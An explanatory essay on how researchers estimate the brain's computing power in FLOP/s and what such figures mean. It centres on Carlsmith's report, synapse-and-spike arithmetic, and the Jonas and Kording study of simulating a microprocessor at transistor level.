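# The operations a brain performs and the compute a machine needs to match it

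## What do people mean by the brain's computing power?

Engineers rate computers by how many arithmetic operations they perform each second, and since the 1950s researchers have tried to estimate a similar figure for the human brain. Much of the motive has been forecasting. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both used such figures to predict when computer hardware would become "equivalent" to a brain. The fullest treatment is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith began by assuming that there was an agreed meaning for the brain's computing power, but he came to think that there was not, and that people switch between several different ideas without noticing.

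### Neurons, arithmetic and memory

The brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites, and these signals shift the voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre (the axon) to junctions with other neurons (synapses). There, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of this effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, and the brain learns partly by changing these weights. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates start by counting these. That count omits slower chemical signals between neurons,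 direct electrical connections between some of them, and any contribution from the brain's non-neuronal cells.

Computer chips perform floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, manages about 1e14 (100 trillion) FLOP/s. Brains do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a translation, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, and it depends on choices about how to translate.

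The compute needed to build an AI system is different from the compute needed to use it. Most current systems are neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers that play a role loosely like that of synaptic weights. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running the network on examples and adjusting the numbers to improve the results. Inference is running the finished network on something new. Training can take far more compute than a single inference. According to figures that Carlsmith cites, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, and its training took about a billion times as much.

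FLOP/s also measures only one aspect of a machine's performance. The machine must store numbers and deliver them to its arithmetic units in time, or those units stand idle. A chatbot writes its answer one word-fragment at a time, and at each step the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that this makes memory the usual limit on the writing stage. They report that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, rose only 17-fold. In a worked case from *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for such systems, a small language model served one user on one chip. Increasing bandwidth by 10% cut the delay by 8.8%, while increasing peak FLOP/s by 10% did not reduce it.

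Memory limits brain models too. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take around 1e14 FLOP/s, which a single recent chip can supply. But the model would also need one to two terabytes of memory, and that chip has 288 gigabytes. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication and estimates only the arithmetic, so readers can't tell from his figures which actual machine would be sufficient.

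### Five quantities

Someone who asks how much computing a brain does might want any of five numbers.

The most literal meaning is an operation count, the number of physical events of some chosen kind that happen in the brain each second. The difficulty is choosing which events to count. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, and a count of either is valid. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins. Converting an operation count to FLOP requires an argument for how many FLOP can stand in for each event, and another that a system built from these substitutes would still work.

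Simulation cost is the compute needed to reproduce a system's internal states at a chosen level of detail. It depends almost entirely on that level. The estimates in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation differ by 28 orders of magnitude between a coarse model of neural populations and one that follows single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model that reproduces the internal causes an "emulation" and reserve "simulation" for one that need only match the outputs, so simulation cost as defined here is what they would call the cost of emulation.

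A large simulation doesn't necessarily do anything a brain does. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network of spiking units at the scale of the cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex commented that researchers can make brain-sized simulations but can't simulate the brain itself.

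Usually, though, people want to know how much compute a machine would need to do what people do. Carlsmith defines performing a task as implementing a specified relation between inputs and outputs. In one of his examples, the input is a plain-English description of a complex software problem, and the output is code that solves it, produced within an hour. In another, the input is a paper submitted to *Nature*, and the output is a review as good as an average referee's, produced within a week. It doesn't matter how the system produces the output, whether it is conscious, or whether it counts as the same person as someone whose brain it copies. An amount of compute is sufficient if, with the right software, it is enough for a machine to do the tasks people do.

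The definition requires the relation to hold over the whole specified range of inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. So whether the model "does what the diarist's brain does" depends on which questions the specification includes.

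Minimum compute is the least compute with which any possible program could do the task. An amount can be sufficient without being the minimum, as Carlsmith illustrates with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a bridge across its river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. The townspeople have one old bridge to learn from. If it is brick, they can count the bricks, and if there are 100,000, they know that 100,000 are enough. If it is steel, they have to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, which is harder but also gives them a sufficient number. In both cases, a better design might need fewer bricks, but they can't tell how few because they studied one bridge and not the theory of bridges.

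Evidence about the brain can show that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to match it. That number is an upper limit on the minimum needed, which could be lower. Some tasks may be an exception. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. For those tasks, the minimum would be close to the upper limit. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

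The remaining quantity is the compute needed to find or train the system. A program can come from training, from the experiments that lead researchers to a design worth training, or from an engineer's insight, which may require almost no compute. A laboratory could own a machine more than fast enough to run a human-level program and still be far from able to produce one.

### Carlsmith's four concepts

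In an appendix, Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the brain's FLOP/s" into four groups and puts each concept through a few tests. He asks whether it picks out a single number, whether it avoids an arbitrary choice of what to look at, and whether, when applied to an ordinary computer, it gives the FLOP/s that the computer actually performs. He calls this last test "one FLOP per FLOP" and credits it to Christiano. Under this test, a method for measuring the capacity of brains should give 1e14 FLOP/s for a V100. He also asks how well existing estimates bear on each concept and how much the concept matters for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

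The simplest concept is the fewest FLOP/s that would match the brain's performance, with no constraints on how the task gets done. In principle this is one definite number, the minimum compute in the last section's bridge. But the brain offers only indirect evidence about it, and it is only loosely relevant to forecasts. Once that many FLOP/s exist, a superintelligent alien could write the program, but that doesn't tell us when humans will. The concept also works badly for a chip running wasteful software, because the chip may be performing far more FLOP/s than its current task requires.

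Requiring the system to be brain-like seems to help, since it rules out exotic shortcuts and makes neuroscience more directly relevant, but it leaves open how brain-like the system must be. Nobody thinks a model has to include every molecule. At the other extreme, a program might split its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, and then do everything inside each half in a maximally efficient way that is quite unlike the brain's. Counting that program as brain-like brings back the problem of theoretical minimums, while excluding it requires someone to draw a line between the two extremes and defend it.

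One option is to require a machine to match only "the brain's algorithm", meaning the steps the brain follows as opposed to the tissue that carries them out. The neuroscientist David Marr drew an influential distinction of this sort between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical implementation. Carlsmith doubts that this option yields one number even for a machine that engineers understand completely, such as the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor, running the video game Donkey Kong. A program that plays the game "the way the 6502 does it" might copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the way the larger units pass data around. All of these are correct descriptions of the same chip, but they take different amounts of compute to copy. Copying transistors badly fails the one-FLOP-per-FLOP test, because a transistor-by-transistor model of a V100 would need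 much more than 1e14 FLOP/s. Copying only the top-level layout can give a figure that is too low.

The most promising fix, proposed by Nick Beckstead, is to require that every state of the algorithm correspond to some state of the brain, and that the transitions between states match too. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but he worries that the answer would still depend on which operations one treats as basic.

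Findability constraints concern how a system could be produced rather than how closely it resembles the brain. They limit the question to the FLOP/s of systems that a particular process could actually produce, such as a training method like today's or an evolution-like search. Carlsmith's preferred version is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match people will in fact use, which is plainly the number a forecaster would want. But nobody can estimate it without first answering hard questions about which kinds of training lead to which abilities.

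The remaining definitions compare the brain directly with a computer. Asking how many operations per second the brain performs runs into the problem with operation counts. Asking how many FLOP/s it performs is little better, because although a few processes in neurons may resemble addition, others would take several FLOP each to capture, which again means estimating the compute a model needs. A subtler proposal is to find the fewest FLOP/s that would suffice for any useful task the device *could* do if programmed with unlimited skill. For a V100 this correctly gives 1e14 FLOP/s, because even a perfect programmer cannot exceed the chip's capacity. For a brain, it is unclear what would count as programming. Teaching someone by talking to them presumably would, and rebuilding their neurons into a different device presumably would not, but many cases fall in between.

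Carlsmith finds none of the four concepts satisfying, which seems right. Those that give a definite number are hard to estimate, and those that neuroscience can inform depend on someone's choice. His main conclusion, that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, is deliberately a claim about sufficient compute, not equivalence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) instead describes him as estimating the computation "being performed in a human brain", which is one of the readings he rejects. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses its own figure of 1e16 FLOP/s as a unit of comparison and does not treat it as enough to reproduce a human mind. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil gave one figure for matching the function of the brain's regions and another, a thousand times higher, for emulating them.

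### A small example

The five quantities can differ even for a trivial task, such as adding up a list of 1,001 evenly spaced numbers like 1 to 1,001. An old electronic adding machine takes the numbers one at a time and so performs 1,000 additions. A quicker method needs only one multiplication. The middle number in an evenly spaced list is also the average, so multiplying it by 1,001 gives the same total.

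Suppose each addition flips 300 switches inside the machine, and a faithful model of the circuit needs 10 FLOP per flip. Suppose also that nobody knows the shortcut, so a search program looks for it. The program first works out the correct answers for 100 sample lists by plain addition, then tries 10,000 short formulas on those lists, at 2 FLOP a try.

| Quantity | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
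| Operation count | Switch flips while the machine adds one list | 300,000 flips |
| Simulation cost | Modelling every flip | 3,000,000 FLOP |
| Sufficient compute | Adding the numbers one by one, as the machine does | 1,000 FLOP |
| Minimum compute | Multiplying the middle number by 1,001 | 1 FLOP |
| Compute to find the program | Searching for the shortcut | 2,100,000 FLOP |

Someone who studied only the adding machine could work out the first three rows but would have no hint of the fourth. The value of 1 FLOP also depends on the assumption about memory. A machine that already stored every possible answer could look up the total without doing any arithmetic, but Carlsmith excludes such giant look-up tables as unrealistic. The value depends on the exact wording of the task too. If the list may contain any numbers, evenly spaced or not, the shortcut fails and the machine has to add every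 entry. The minimum then rises to 1,000 FLOP, the same number the old machine performs.

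## How are the brain's operations counted?

Estimates based on spikes through synapses multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the FLOP needed to model each spike's arrival. Nobody knows any of these three inputs well. Carlsmith uses the term "mechanistic method" for estimates that, like these, start from the brain's biological parts.

### Synapses, spikes and arithmetic

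The brain has about 1e11 neurons, and most estimates give each between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. That makes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in all.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually find rates between 0.01 and 10. Even those may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. The brain's energy supply also limits the rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second from each neuron, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith gives these calculations the most weight and uses a rate of 0.1 to 1, which means that between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

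Carlsmith's low estimate is 1 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. When a spike arrives, a program can add the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. It doesn't need to multiply anything, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition also needn't be as precise as a standard FLOP, which works on 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, because a synapse seems able to hold few distinct strengths.

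Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP. The channels that a spike opens take time to close, so the spike's effect on the receiving neuron changes over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP to compute this changing effect. Carlsmith rounds up generously, partly to cover the randomness of real synapses, where a spike sometimes releases no chemical.

The multiplication then gives these results, in FLOP/s:

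| Synapses | FLOP per arrival | 0.1 spikes per second | 1 spike per second | 10 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 1 | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| 1e15 | 1 | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| 1e14 | 100 | 1e15 | 1e16 | 1e17 |
| 1e15 | 100 | 1e16 | 1e17 | 1e18 |

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s covers the columns for 0.1 and 1 spike per second. He thinks an average of 10 spikes per second is possible, but only if Lennie's energy figures are wrong by a factor of ten or more. Two of the four orders of magnitude in his range come from uncertainty about biological facts, and the other two come from a judgement about how much arithmetic an adequate model needs, which better counts of synapses or spikes wouldn't settle.

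The calculation also implicitly assumes that idle synapses need no compute. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, often of one millisecond. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 1 FLOP per update, this takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s before adding any detail. Carlsmith thinks that skipping idle synapses is an engineering problem and that the brain's tasks don't rule it out, but he concedes that the estimate depends heavily on budgeting by spikes.

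Several earlier writers did the same multiplication with different inputs. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 operations per second. In 1998 Nick Bostrom got 1e17 by assuming 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Kurzweil (1999) got 2e16 from 1e14 connections, each making 200 calculations per second. Because all three used the same method, their rough agreement doesn't show that the method is right. Their totals also depend on high activity rates. At one spike per second, Merkle's falls to 1e15, Bostrom's to about 2.5e15 and Kurzweil's to 1e14.

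### Firing decisions and learning

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but on Carlsmith's figures a synapse receives a spike once a second at most, while a model may have to check each neuron every millisecond. These two differences roughly cancel, so the compute needed for firing decisions may not be negligible.

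The compute needed to determine whether a neuron fires depends on the model used. The least demanding is a rule from artificial neural networks that passes on a positive total input and replaces a negative one with zero. At 1 FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds, it needs 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs 13 FLOP per neuron every millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents crossing a neuron's membrane, needs 120 FLOP per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith uses this as his high figure but suspects it is more than necessary. He gives less weight to an estimate of about 1e21 FLOP/s, based on a deep neural network trained to imitate one detailed neuron model.

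Carlsmith's biggest doubt about firing concerns dendrites. Simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body, but real dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why this might not add much compute. Many of these effects amount to adding up some of the neuron's inputs and then applying a nonlinear step, such as a threshold. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these steps than there are inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron without dendrites adds 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and applies one nonlinear step at 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches that each have their own nonlinear step, the total rises only to 1,120.

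Carlsmith points out that the argument is weaker than it looks, because it includes computation for all 1,000 inputs at every step, while his synapse count includes only those that receive a spike. At one spike per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If the neuron has 100 branches and each needs a 10-FLOP step every millisecond, the branches need a thousand times as much computation as the synapses. Across 1e11 neurons that makes 1e17 FLOP/s, which is still within Carlsmith's range, but at the very top.

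Everything so far assumes that synaptic weights stay fixed, but a brain that never learned couldn't do many of the tasks people do. Some changes involved in learning are rare enough to add almost no compute. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses sit) disappear and form over two weeks. Synaptic weights can change much faster. Under Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to activity on both sides of it, an update might take 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes about twice as much compute as running the network without learning. A model that gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, might take up to 30 times as much compute as one with a single number per synapse.

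Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for learning per spike through a synapse, and several of the experts he consulted were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording was an exception, suggesting that the brain may tune its ion channels as well as its synapses. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

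Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other signals, most of which are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, a slow-acting chemical messenger, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, use far less energy than neurons. Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to leave out. If a model has to update them every millisecond, they could account for most of the compute unless they are about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith mostly defers on this to neuroscientists, who tend to treat these connections as minor.

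Synaptic transmission, firing and learning each have a top figure of 1e17 FLOP/s, but this agreement shouldn't be taken as three lines of evidence converging. Carlsmith says he started from 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse and then noticed that a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover various complications. He doesn't add the three figures together, because a total of 3e17 would suggest more precision than the inputs have.

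### How the level of detail changes the answer

Counting something smaller than synapses gives a much bigger number. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for each spike through a synapse, to capture interactions in dendrites, and reached 1e19 per second as an upper bound for simulating a person. Thagard counted proteins and put their number at "a billion times 100 billion, or 10^17", though the product is 1e20. Carlsmith records Thagard's estimate as 1e21 calculations per second, while Sandberg and Bostrom list it as 1e23. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasts, reprinted Sandberg and Bostrom's list with a warning that some of its entries do not look credible.

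Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates show the effect of detail most clearly because they use the same formula at every level of detail. They multiply the number of things a model must update by the FLOP per update and the updates per second.

| What the model follows | Things to update | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Listed FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
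| Individual spiking neurons | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 1e15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 1e18 quantities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 quantities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e25 molecules | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

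Time resolution alone accounts for 13 of the 28 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest figures. The entry for individual spiking neurons is listed as 1e18, but Carlsmith noticed that its inputs multiply to 1e19.

That entry is also close to what Carlsmith describes. With 1e15 synapses, one spike per second and 1 FLOP per spike, he would get 1e15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs give 10,000 times as much for the same number of synapses, because they include ten times the arithmetic per update and a thousand updates a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Estimates can therefore differ by four orders of magnitude even when they all treat neurons and synapses as the right level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a mouse brain is 1e14 FLOP/s. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons, so their figure scales up to 1e17, which is between the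 other two.

Sandberg and Bostrom polled a workshop on brain emulation in 2007, and most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between individual spiking neurons and concentrations of small molecules. AI Impacts gives 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s for the levels in that span, all above Carlsmith's range. The workshop was considering emulation, while Carlsmith only needs a machine that performs the same tasks, so the estimates don't quite contradict each other. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation also aren't a random sample of neuroscientists.

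### The dispute over defaults

Carlsmith's experts disagreed about where to start as well as about the numbers. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want strong evidence before adding anything to it, while others start with the brain's full biophysical detail and leave something out only if strong evidence supports doing so. Evidence of either kind is scarce, so the answer depends heavily on the starting point.

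The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that a simple model, something like integrate-and-fire, captures what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Such a model adds up a neuron's inputs and fires at a threshold. Artificial networks made of even simpler units perform very complex tasks, so simple units can at least be useful. Christiano added that it is hard to name any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations offer a useful property that simpler building blocks lack.

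Open Philanthropy consulted Stephen Larson about the compute needed to model biophysical processes. Larson works at MetaCell and on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm. He thinks nobody yet knows how much a model of the brain can be simplified, so the sensible default is the most conservative estimate. He also warned that the successes of simple models may be a biased sample, because they leave out the systems on which those models fail. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. A lack of FLOP/s doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though, so the worm is better evidence of gaps in knowledge than of a large compute requirement.

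Neuroscientists struggle to test how detailed a neuron model must be because they don't know what most circuits are for. They can compare a model's spikes with a real neuron's, but they can't check whether the errors matter to the circuit's function. Carlsmith compares matching spikes in this way to predicting a conversation's pauses, volume and common sounds without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

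Even where a circuit's function is fairly clear, there can be evidence both for and against relying on simplified models of neurons. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce a rhythm that drives muscles. Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models, which ignore the neuron's branching shape, reproduce this rhythm well. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that its biological machinery also lets it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't do.

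Carlsmith responds that neuroscientists have good reason to keep studying the details until someone shows that they don't matter, but that anyone who has to bet now on where the science will end up should ask what is likely. Being unable to rule out a complicated mechanism, he argues, is not a reason to expect one. That seems right, but the bettor still needs a default assumption, because any bet made on thin evidence depends heavily on what the bettor found plausible beforehand. Carlsmith leans towards simplicity, and acknowledges that the way he found his experts probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates.

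### Why 1e15, and why 1e21?

1e15 FLOP/s is the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, and roughly Carlsmith's median for the compute needed to run the type of brain model he takes most seriously. He weighs the ways the range could be wrong before concluding that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain.

The estimate could be too low if dendrites or learning are more complicated than he assumes, or if the brain generally needs very fine timing. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 millionths of a second. There are many such possibilities, but they aren't independent. A brain that does elaborate computation inside its synapses probably does it in its dendrites too, so the chance that at least one possibility is true is lower than their number suggests.

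The range could also be far too high. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can vary along only about ten dimensions, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity. A computer's components are reliable, so it might replace the whole group with a few variables. Carlsmith didn't investigate this possibility in depth and says it would be his first priority with more time, but he finds the arguments for a lower range stronger than those for a higher one.

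Carlsmith also gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s, based largely on arguments about how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. Neither 1e15 nor 1e21 FLOP/s is an estimate of the minimum. Even if 1e15 FLOP/s is not enough to run a model of the brain, it might be enough for a program that matches the brain's abilities by working in some other way.

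## Why does simulating a computer cost more than the computation it performs?

Nobody knows which of the brain's details a model can safely leave out. Engineers do know this about the computers they design, so they can simulate a computer in full detail and measure how much extra work the unnecessary details add.

### A games chip and a graphics chip

The microprocessor in Carlsmith's Donkey Kong example is the MOS 6502, and a nearly identical chip ran an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team photographed the 6502's silicon through a microscope, traced how its 3,510 transistors connect, and wrote a simulator that works out the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording used an optimised version that ran 1,000 of the chip's clock cycles each second. The real chip runs about 1.19 million cycles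 a second in the console, so the simulator takes about 20 minutes to run one second of a game.

Programs called emulators run the same games without modelling any transistors. An emulator reads the game's next instruction, such as adding two numbers, and carries it out on a few stored values. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and colleagues (2013) built *The Arcade Learning Environment*, a test bed for game-playing AI, around an Atari emulator. They report that it produces up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with the console's 60. That equals about 120 million cycles of the original chip every second, roughly 100,000 times as fast as the transistor-level simulator. The two programs ran on different computers, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful.

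The V100, the graphics chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, has a similar theoretical gap. It has 21.1 billion transistors and a top clock speed of about 1.5 billion cycles a second. If every transistor switched once per cycle, the chip would make about 3e19 switches a second, or about 300,000 for every FLOP. The 1e14 figure applies to the low-precision matrix arithmetic that AI programs use. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the chip performs about 1.6e13 FLOP/s, which raises the ratio to about 2 million.

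This calculation allows up to one switch per transistor per cycle, but most transistors switch less often, especially those that store data. If only a tenth of them switch in a typical cycle, the chip still makes 30,000 switches per FLOP. A simulation would also need more than one FLOP to model each switch. At 10 FLOP per switch, the figure in the adding-machine example, simulating a V100 at full activity and full speed would take 3e20 FLOP/s, or about three million V100s. An analyst who knew nothing about the chip's design and allowed one FLOP per switch would estimate its capacity at up to 300,000 times the real figure.

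### Where the extra cost comes from

Suppose a program tells the 6502 to add two numbers. An emulator does one addition and updates a few markers, such as the one that records whether the result was zero. Between instructions, the chip's registers, which hold the values it is working on, contain only 56 bits. A transistor-level simulator has to work out which of the chip's 3,510 transistors are on. A change on one wire can alter others, so it repeats this work until the circuit settles. The addition takes at least two clock cycles, so checking each transistor just once per cycle would take about 7,000 checks. The simulator can save time by skipping parts of the circuit where nothing changed, but it still does far more work than the emulator to get the same eight-bit answer.

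The emulator can skip this work because the chip's designers made most of the physics irrelevant to the result. They chose one range of voltages to stand for 1 and another to stand for 0, and built each circuit to respond the same way to any voltage within a range. The clock gives the signals time to settle before the next step begins, so their exact path doesn't matter either. A vast number of different physical histories therefore count as the same addition, but a simulator that follows the physics has to distinguish between them.

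The choice of units makes the gap wider. A FLOP is a large operation made of many simple logical steps. If a V100 uses up to 300,000 switches to perform one FLOP, then a simulator that performs one FLOP for each simulated switch uses up to 300,000 real switches to represent one.

Simulating a computer doesn't have to take this much extra compute. Computer scientists often reason about Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes by following a fixed table of rules. Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, proved that a machine with two tapes can simulate a machine with any fixed number of tapes with little slowdown. If the original takes T steps, the simulation takes at most about T × log T, multiplied by a constant that depends on the original machine but not on how long it runs. For a run of a trillion steps, the logarithm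 (to base 2) is only about 40. The same technique works for a universal machine, which follows another machine's table of rules given as input. The constant can be large, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a low overhead in every practical case, but it shows that the overhead per step grows very slowly as runs get longer.

The theorem assumes that the simulator already has the other machine's rules. Atari emulators are fast because their programmers had a published list of the 6502 processor's instructions and what each one does, but nobody has such a list for the brain.

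### Looking for the program without the manual

Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods could recover this kind of description from the chip itself. They recorded the simulated chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain. They had advantages that neuroscientists studying a brain lack, including a perfect wiring diagram and a complete record of every transistor.

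The researchers began by damaging the chip, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games. Forcing on any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 each stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

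Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for whether one region influences another detected some real connections and missed others. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, some of which matched real signals, including the chip's clock. None of these methods revealed how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

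The simulator was too slow to play the games for any useful length of time, so the recordings cover only a narrow range of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from damaging the chip if they could have made it repeat a single operation. They also caution against generalising from processors to brains, though they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

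The researchers had a perfect simulation that ran the games by tracking every transistor, but nothing in their analyses would have let them write an emulator, which would have needed less compute. A team with a working simulation of a brain could likewise go a long time without finding a way to run it with less compute. The compute the simulation used would then reflect the team's ignorance as much as the brain's computation.

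Judging the brain's capacity by how fast people do arithmetic would be the opposite mistake, because it would give too low an estimate. Someone doing long division on paper completes less than one single-digit step a second. Carlsmith gives the similar example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head, which would take a computer one FLOP. On his figures, at least 1e13 spikes arrive at synapses during each second of the effort. This slowness doesn't mean that the brain's capacity is less than 1 FLOP/s, because evolution did not shape it to do arithmetic. Carlsmith thinks that recognising objects such as predators and food is a better test of what the brain can do.

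The person also knows the rules of long division perfectly, but the brain is poorly suited to carrying them out. Knowing the right description therefore keeps the overhead low only when the hardware suits the steps in that description. An estimate of the brain's compute can be far too low if it is based on a task the brain does badly, or far too high if it is based on every physical event in the brain.

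### One neuron as a deep network

The same questions arise for a single cell. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London looked for an artificial network that could imitate a neuron. They didn't have a full record of a real neuron's inputs and outputs, so they used a detailed computer model of a large cell from the fifth layer of the cortex. They fed random inputs to the model's synapses and trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the model would fire and what its voltage would be.

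The network that worked had seven layers, each with 128 channels (sets of artificial units). According to figures that Carlsmith quotes, it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. It scored 0.991 on a standard measure of how well it distinguished moments with a spike from moments without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Carlsmith calculated the compute required from the network's dimensions. The first layer takes 1,278 synaptic inputs over a 35-millisecond window and feeds 128 channels, which requires 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million more. The total is roughly 10 million multiply-add pairs per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s for the cell. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain, or 1e21 if each pair counts as one operation.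 Carlsmith reports that Beniaguev thought the single-cell calculation looked about right.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a channel whose opening depends on both a chemical signal and the local voltage. When the researchers removed its effects from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This links the large amount of compute to a specific mechanism in real cortical neurons.

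A brain may need less than 1e21 FLOP/s, however. The network had to reproduce the voltage as well as the timing of spikes to the millisecond, and the rest of the brain may not depend on either at that precision. The researchers expected that a smaller network might be enough, and they released their data so that others could look for one.

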